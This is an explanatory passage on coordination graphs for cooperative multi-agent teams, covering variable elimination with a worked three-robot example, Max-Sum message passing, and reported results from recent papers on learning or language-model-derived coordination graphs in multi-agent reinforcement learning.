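If all the players want the same thing, the difficulty is finding the best of m^n joint actions. A coordination graph describes the reward of such a team as a sum of local terms, usually one for each pair of agents joined by an edge:

reward(a) = sum over edges {i, j} of f_ij(a_i, a_j).

Every agent receives the whole sum, so the dependency graph of this game can be complete even if the coordination graph has few edges. But when agent i switches actions, only the terms on i's own edges change. If we drop the other terms from each agent's payoff, we get a polymatrix game on the coordination graph with the same best responses. The best joint action is always a pure equilibrium, but other pure equilibria may be worse.

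Suppose three robots each go left or right. Robots 1 and 2 earn the team 4 if both go left, 3 if both go right, and 0 otherwise. Robots 2 and 3 earn the team 3 if both go right, 1 if robot 2 goes left and robot 3 goes right, and 0 otherwise. Robots 1 and 3 share no payoff term, so we can eliminate them separately by finding their best replies to each of robot 2's actions.

| Robot 2 | Robot 1's best reply | Term for 1 and 2 | Robot 3's best reply | Term for 2 and 3 | Total |
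|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 4 | Right | 1 | 5 |
| Right | Right | 3 | Right | 3 | 6 |

The best joint action is for all three robots to go right. The first row is also an equilibrium, because any robot that switched alone would lower the total. Robots that improve one at a time could therefore get stuck there.

Elimination works like TreeNash, but each table entry holds the best achievable reward instead of a 0 or 1. On a chain of 20 robots, it reads 76 numbers instead of checking about a million joint actions. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) notes that exact maximisation takes time exponential in the coordination graph's treewidth and is NP-hard on general graphs. It also proves that pairwise terms can't represent every reward. For example, they can't represent a reward that a team of three robots gets only if all three press a button.

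Max-Sum replaces elimination with repeated messages between neighbouring agents. Each message gives, for every action of the receiver, the best total reward the sender's choice can achieve, including the messages from the sender's other neighbours. This finds the best joint action on a tree, but there is no general guarantee on a graph with cycles, because a message can return to where it started and count the same reward twice. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) avoids choosing a graph by joining every pair of agents, which gives 45 pairs for its largest team of ten.

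### Learning the coordination graph during training

Usually nobody knows the local terms in advance. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team practises a task many times and trains neural networks to predict how much reward its actions will eventually bring. The team can learn a graph at the same time.

Gupta, Hare and colleagues (*Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) tested such a method, DMCG, on four cooperative tasks. They compared it with a method that always uses a complete graph and with Wang and colleagues' method, which removes edges whose payoffs vary little. They trained each method four times per task. Higher scores are better.

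| Task | DMCG | Complete graph | Sparse learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather: five agents meet at the right place | 98% | 78% | 67% |
| Disperse: twelve agents staff hospitals as needed | −1.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Pursuit: ten agents catch prey in pairs | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Hallway: groups reach a goal together | 99% | 98% | 5% |

DMCG did better than the complete graph on every task, though only slightly on Pursuit and Hallway, and training took two to six times as long. DMCG still splits the reward over all pairs and uses its learned graphs only to determine how agents combine their observations, so these results don't show that a learned graph can replace the complete one. The method that did remove pairs from the reward scored worse than the complete graph on three of the four tasks.

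Duan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also learn a graph for sharing information. Their method divides agents into groups and makes links within a group easier to keep than links between groups. In a simulated battle with three types of unit, it won 81.4% of games, compared with 38.6% for a method without a graph and 20% for one with a fixed communication graph.

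The comparison with the fixed graph is weak, because the fixed-graph method ran with its published settings and only one of its five training runs succeeded. The graph also doesn't account for the whole improvement. Pruning the links without compressing the messages had a win rate of 50.2%, while compressing the messages on a graph from an earlier learning method had a win rate of 75.5%. In a battle with 25 identical units, where groups have little meaning, treating all links alike did about as well as the full method (96.5% against 97.2%). In another simulated battle, with 100 agents, the full method was the only method tested that had a positive average score.

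These experiments judge a graph by the team's reward, so they don't test whether its edges match the real dependencies in the task. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna, 2026) also judges graphs by reward, but it gets them from a language model instead of learning them from practice. The model receives a short description of what each agent observes and estimates, from 0 to 1, how much each pair would benefit from coordinating. The resulting graphs improved performance on four simple cooperative tasks, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was large enough to produce useful ones.
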